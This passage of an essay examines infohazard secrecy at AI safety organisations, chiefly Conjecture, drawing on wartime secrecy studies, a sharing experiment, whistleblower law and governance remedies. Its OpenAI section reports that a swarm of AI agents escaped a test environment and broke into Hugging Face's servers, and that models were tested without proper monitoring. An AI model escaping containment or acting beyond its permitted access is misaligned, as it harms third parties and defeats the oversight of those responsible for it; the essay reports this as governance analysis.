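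Capabilities research is a much larger field than alignment research, and its researchers share results freely, test ideas faster and usually have better mentors. Millidge concluded that alignment researchers needed to share even more freely to catch up. He had also seen people use infohazard concerns to discourage colleagues from passing on papers that anyone could read online. This leaves alignment researchers less informed without hiding anything from capabilities researchers, though it may avoid drawing attention to those papers.

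Tamsin Leake started from the same difference in size and reached the opposite conclusion. Millidge's argument is stronger for findings that mainly help safety research, while Leake's is stronger for methods that make training cheaper.

Readers who disagreed with Millidge also pointed out that some sciences depend on a few people. Claude Shannon worked out most of the central results of information theory by himself and surprised nearly everyone when he published them in 1948. If alignment needs one insight of that kind, a small private group might find it. But many other engineers needed decades to turn Shannon's theory into efficient ways of sending data, and they could do so only because he had published it.

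### What happened when other researchers lost access

Historical research supports Millidge's general point that scientists do worse when they can't see important results. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines the First World War, which delayed deliveries of foreign journals and split scientists into two hostile camps. After the war, the Allied side boycotted German and Austrian scientists. The share of citations that went to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85%.

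The economists compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp with those who had relied on leading research from home. American biochemists were in the first group and American biologists in the second. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Across all fields, output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%.

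These scientists lost access to almost everything from the other side, whereas alignment researchers can still read whatever other groups publish. But the result for the top 1% suggests that infohazard policies, which aim to catch the most powerful findings, may keep back what other researchers need most, even when an organisation withholds very little.

The Second World War is a closer comparison, because the US government ordered inventors to keep quiet. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, covering inventions such as radar and synthetic rubber. The government cancelled nearly all the orders at the end of 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

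Gross measured how the gap in later citations between secret and ordinary patents of the same type and year changed as the secrecy got shorter. A direct comparison of the two groups would have been misleading, because the government chose the more important inventions to keep secret. Among inventions without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, after allowing for the trend in ordinary patents. Only citations by others changed, while inventors cited their own secret patents at the same rate, as one would expect if secrecy reduced citations by keeping other people from learning about the inventions.

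The damage was mostly temporary. The difference appeared in patents filed three or four years after the original invention and later faded, so secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions without permanently suppressing the original ideas. Secrecy also did what the government wanted, since new technical terms from secret patents were no more common in books than those from other patents until 1945, when their use jumped.

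Gross found no detectable effect on citations for firms that did research for the government. These firms could ask for permission to share a secret invention with others, especially military suppliers, and that sharing may have protected follow-on work. If so, the result supports the idea of trusted readers. But the contractors also had a guaranteed customer, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

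Secrecy also changed what inventors worked on. Those with a large share of secret patents in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was concentrated among small firms and those without government contracts. MIRI, by contrast, had expected secrecy to make its researchers more willing to explore risky subjects. The difference may be financial, since the firms had hoped to sell their inventions and MIRI's researchers had not.

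### A contest with and without sharing

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested whether people solve a problem better when they see one another's unfinished work, which these wartime studies can't show. They randomly assigned 733 programmers and scientists to three groups and gave them two weeks to improve an algorithm for analysing biological data. In one group, everyone could immediately see and copy every solution. In another, solutions stayed sealed until the end. The third group had a mixture of the two rules.

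| | Sealed until the end | Mixture | Shared at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a solution | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Solutions submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The sharing group produced the best solution, and its active members reported working less, about 10 hours each compared with 14 in the sealed group. Most of them studied other people's solutions and concentrated on the promising approaches. Sharing mainly helped the strongest entries, since the median score was slightly lower than in the sealed group.

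This is only weak support for Millidge's view that feedback from others helps people drop bad ideas. Each rule was tested only once, and Boudreau and Lakhani warned against assuming that sharing would produce better solutions elsewhere. A review on Jotwell, a site about new legal scholarship, added that payouts were lower in the sharing group, which makes it harder to tell what caused the differences.

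Boudreau and Lakhani's results suggest that early sharing is probably more useful when people already know an approach that works. When they don't, keeping work secret until it is finished may encourage them to try more approaches. Alignment has no agreed solution, so this is an argument for letting groups work separately for a while. But the secret solutions in the study became available after two weeks, and neither Conjecture nor MIRI set a deadline for disclosing secret work.

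## Who can check the person who controls the secrets?

A company that keeps findings secret needs someone to decide when secrecy does more good than harm, and its staff need a way to tell whether that person decides well. At Conjecture, Leahy made those decisions. As infohazard coordinator, he knew about every restricted project, could veto new members and ruled on whether a leak was intentional. As chief executive, he also had the most say in what the company did with its findings.

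He couldn't release a secret finding, or whitelist a single fact about it, unless every project member agreed, but he could keep information from people much more easily. For example, he was supposed to veto a new member only based on private information, but the team couldn't tell whether he had any.

### Safeguards against the coordinator

Leahy had to judge suspected leaks in front of everyone who knew the secret, so Conjecture wrote that he "may unilaterally decide, but has his reputation and trust at stake". This gives some protection, because a leader who is seen firing someone unfairly will struggle to keep the others. But in a silo of five plus Leahy, only four other people would witness a ruling against a member. All four work for Leahy, and they can't fully explain the case to the rest of the company without revealing the secret.

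If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would judge him, although Alfour's own interests kept him from being impartial. As a co-founder, he had good reason to avoid a scandal that could ruin the company, but in theory he also stood to gain from a guilty verdict because he was next in line to be coordinator. The rules also didn't require Alfour to know about every project, so somebody might have had to tell him the secret before he could decide whether Leahy had leaked it. Conjecture didn't have to bring in outside reviewers for such a case.

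All these safeguards concern leaks. Suppose a chief executive uses a secret method for cheaper training to build a stronger commercial model. He has done what the policy was meant to stop others from doing, but he has broken none of the published secrecy rules because he has told nobody outside the silo. There is no evidence that Leahy did this, and Conjecture had separately promised not to push the frontier. But only people inside the silo could have noticed a breach of that promise, and they weren't free to tell anyone else, including the two staff confidants.

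### The critique of June 2023

The two anonymous critics who reviewed Conjecture in June 2023 complained, among other things, that its policy of keeping work in silos gave Leahy even more power than the head of an ordinary technology company has. They said employees might not know that large parts of the company's work existed, so they couldn't judge its strategy or tell whether it was adding to the risk from AI. The critics admitted that they didn't know how serious this problem was, because they didn't know how much of the work was secret. They didn't object to silos in general, which they compared to the practice of hedge funds and classified research, and thought Conjecture might be right to use them.

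They also doubted that the policy would last. As far as they knew, it was an internal document that Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn. The founders held most of the votes, and venture capitalists owned about a third of the company. The critics described how commercial pressure might build. If Conjecture found a promising product, a competitor could copy it and run it on a better model. Conjecture would then have to train a stronger model itself or pay a competitor for access to one.

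The critics went through Leahy's record to show that his views on secrecy might change again. In 2019, as a student, he planned to publish his partial copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, let others talk him out of it, and then released it a week after OpenAI released the original. By 2021 he was arguing that releasing large models would help alignment. A year later he introduced one of the strictest secrecy policies in the field. This is weaker evidence than the point about ownership, since someone can reasonably change his mind as models become more capable, and the critics found some of his arguments plausible. But staff who have accepted years of secrecy under a rule need to know that the rule won't disappear when one person changes his mind, even for good reasons.

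The critics showed Conjecture a draft before publication. Its leaders called the article "a hit piece, whether intentional or not". They said it contained inaccuracies, attacked strategies the company had already dropped, described private conversations too vaguely for anyone to answer, and criticised Leahy at length without saying anything positive about him. They agreed, as they had already written, that their research output had been weak. They thought a disagreement about strategy had turned into an attack on their reputation because Conjecture had criticised people in the field who supported OpenAI and Anthropic. They wouldn't answer in detail unless the critics rewrote the article, but they offered to debate anyone and to publish the August 2022 discussions if the other participants agreed. They also offered to help create a questionnaire for every AI organisation to answer about its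 plans.

Some of this was fair. The critics relied on unnamed sources for accusations about how Conjecture presented itself to funders and officials, and said they couldn't give details. The company could hardly refute an accusation without knowing what it had allegedly done, much as outsiders can't refute a claim about a secret finding. The critics later adopted a more neutral tone and made it clearer that Leahy had publicly admitted to mistakes in his GPT-2 work.

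Conjecture could have answered the questions about its infohazard policy without discussing anyone's private conversations. It could have said whether Leahy alone could repeal the policy, and whether anybody else knew about all the secret projects. Its reply didn't mention the policy or address the critics' proposal to move voting control to an independent board once the company reached a certain size.

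### When employees can't compare notes

Millidge warned that a dishonest leader could abuse infohazard rules. The leader could justify a strange order by claiming a good reason that was too dangerous to share. He could also stop employees from comparing what they had seen, and threaten anyone who complained with dismissal or public shaming for spreading dangerous information. Millidge gave no example of this. The risk is greatest where the leader also decides what counts as an infohazard, because he can then restrict the evidence against himself.

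Suppose a company has three siloed teams. One works on cheaper training, another on better training data, and the third on making models follow instructions. The chief executive plans to combine their results in a powerful commercial model, but only he knows this. Each team sees its work as a research project that might help safety. In an ordinary company, the teams would probably discover the plan by talking to each other.

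An employee who does find out has to consider her nondisclosure agreement. Conjecture's would have repeated its infohazard policy, which, as published, has no exception for telling a regulator, a lawyer or a court. On a plain reading, the company would have to fire an employee who reported wrongdoing, because she would have disclosed the information on purpose. Conjecture promised to protect people who raised concerns in good faith, but the promise appears in a passage about mistakes and doesn't specify whom an employee could tell.

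Better drafting would solve only part of the problem, since a complaint can itself spread a dangerous finding. If an employee posts the training method online to prove her case, she does the harm that the policy was meant to prevent. But she can usually describe what the company did without explaining how the method works. A sensible exception would let her report the company's conduct to a lawyer or public authority immediately, and share the technical details only when an investigator asks for them in confidence.

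### What the law protects

Employment law overrides some of what a company puts in a contract. Three sets of rules matter most for the organisations discussed here.

| Place | Main protection in 2026 | Does it cover small organisations? |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a contract term void if it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure | Yes, whatever their size |
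| EU | The 2019 whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of that Act from August 2026 | Yes, though most firms with fewer than 50 workers needn't set up an internal reporting channel |
| California | The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers | No, it applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model |

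Of the three laws, only California's was written specifically for AI companies, and it doesn't cover MIRI or METR because neither trains models on that scale. Their Californian staff can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report suspected lawbreaking.

This leaves a gap for infohazards, because it usually isn't illegal to make AI more powerful, or for a company to break a promise of secrecy it made to itself. The EU's AI Act mostly doesn't cover research on models that aren't yet on the market. British law is broader because it also protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger. A Conjecture employee could have tried to rely on that, but she would have had to persuade a tribunal that it was reasonable to see a cheaper training method as a safety risk. She would also have faced stricter conditions if she had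 gone to a newspaper instead of her employer, a lawyer or a suitable public body.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a dismissal over secret information. In July, the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate and that METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

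OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but the company gave no specifics and didn't link the firings to METR.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The three gave a fuller account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the work was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning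 open to monitoring. He had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she could read because of earlier recruiting work. She had asked the IT department to end her access, but it failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

Press reports gave another reason for the firings. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) added that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say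 they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Using disappearing messages doesn't prove they did, since careful people also use them for innocent conversations, but it deletes evidence that could have cleared them.

The two sides' accounts are partly compatible, because Korbak could have been doing his job by talking to METR and still have broken a rule about how to do it. A lot depends on whether the rules were clear at the time, as OpenAI says, or still changing, as the researchers say. OpenAI could help outsiders judge this by publishing the rules for working with METR as they stood in August, which shouldn't require revealing anything about its models.

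The dismissals matter for METR whoever is right. An evaluator learns a great deal from employees who explain what the documents leave out. If employees think they could be fired for a badly judged message, they will explain less. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI might use their firing as a reason to cut back its work with outside auditors. They asked the company to write down how staff may work with auditors, and to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

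California's new law probably covers OpenAI's safety staff, but it wouldn't have helped much here. It protects reports to public authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, not reports to METR or a researcher at Redwood.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, reporting the problem internally did little good. According to Constantin, the lawmakers also complained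 that OpenAI hadn't mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

OpenAI's rules protect commercial secrets, whereas Conjecture's policy covers infohazards. Conjecture's was better in one respect, because the colleagues who knew a secret would at least have seen how the company reached its verdict. At OpenAI, according to the researchers, colleagues heard rumours instead, including one about a board-level memo that nobody had ever raised with the three.

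### Possible remedies

Several changes would make it harder for one person to misuse secrecy. They differ in how soon they would reveal a problem and how a determined leader could get around them.

| Remedy | When it could reveal misuse | How a leader could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A second person with full access | At once | Choose a loyal friend |
| An outside reviewer | Within months | Leave a project off the list |
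| A sealed record opened later | After years | Write a misleading record |
| Secrecy that expires | At the next deadline | Renew everything automatically |

The second person, whom Ben Pace suggested as a partner for discussing strategy, could also act as a check, but only if the chief executive couldn't easily dismiss them. A board member without a large shareholding would be better placed than a co-founder. Even then, two people who can discuss their secrets only with each other may gradually come to think alike.

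An outside reviewer is more independent, but under Conjecture's rules, outside reviewers would have seen only projects that the members already wanted to make public. A leader who was misusing a finding would never have sent it to them. The reviewer therefore needs to choose what to inspect. Suppose a company has 12 secret projects, one of which its leader is misusing, and the reviewer examines three at random each quarter. The reviewer has a 25% chance of examining the misused project in any quarter and about a 68% chance over a year. The leader could leave that project off the list given to the reviewer, but employees could guard against this by privately asking the reviewer whether their own project was on it.

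Keeping a sealed record would reveal the secrets to fewer people. For each secret project, the company would write down who asked for secrecy, what harm they expected, who objected and what the company later did with the result. It would give an encrypted copy to a law firm, to open after five years or when the company closes. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters calculated from the contents. Anyone who later sees the file can recalculate the string to check whether anyone has altered it, while the string by itself reveals practically nothing. Publishing one fingerprint per quarter for the whole record would also hide the number of projects. When Conjecture wound down, such a record would have given an outsider a reason and a date to review its old decisions.

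Expiry dates would prompt a review of secrets that nobody has thought about for a while. An expired project should go to the outside reviewer, because publishing a dangerous finding automatically would be reckless. Anyone who wants to renew the secrecy would have to give a reason in writing, and the coordinator shouldn't be able to renew it alone.

The policy itself, by contrast, should be hard to change, since the critics worried that Conjecture's leaders could drop it too easily. A company could commit to giving its staff and the public 90 days' notice before weakening its rules. That wouldn't stop a determined owner, but employees would have time to object or leave. The critics' proposal went further. Conjecture would have changed its corporate charter so that voting control passed to an independent board once the company's valuation or total investment crossed a threshold, or when there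 were signs that AGI was close. The founders and investors would have kept their financial stake, but they would have had to agree to the change early, because investors who have paid for votes are unlikely to give them up once the company becomes valuable.
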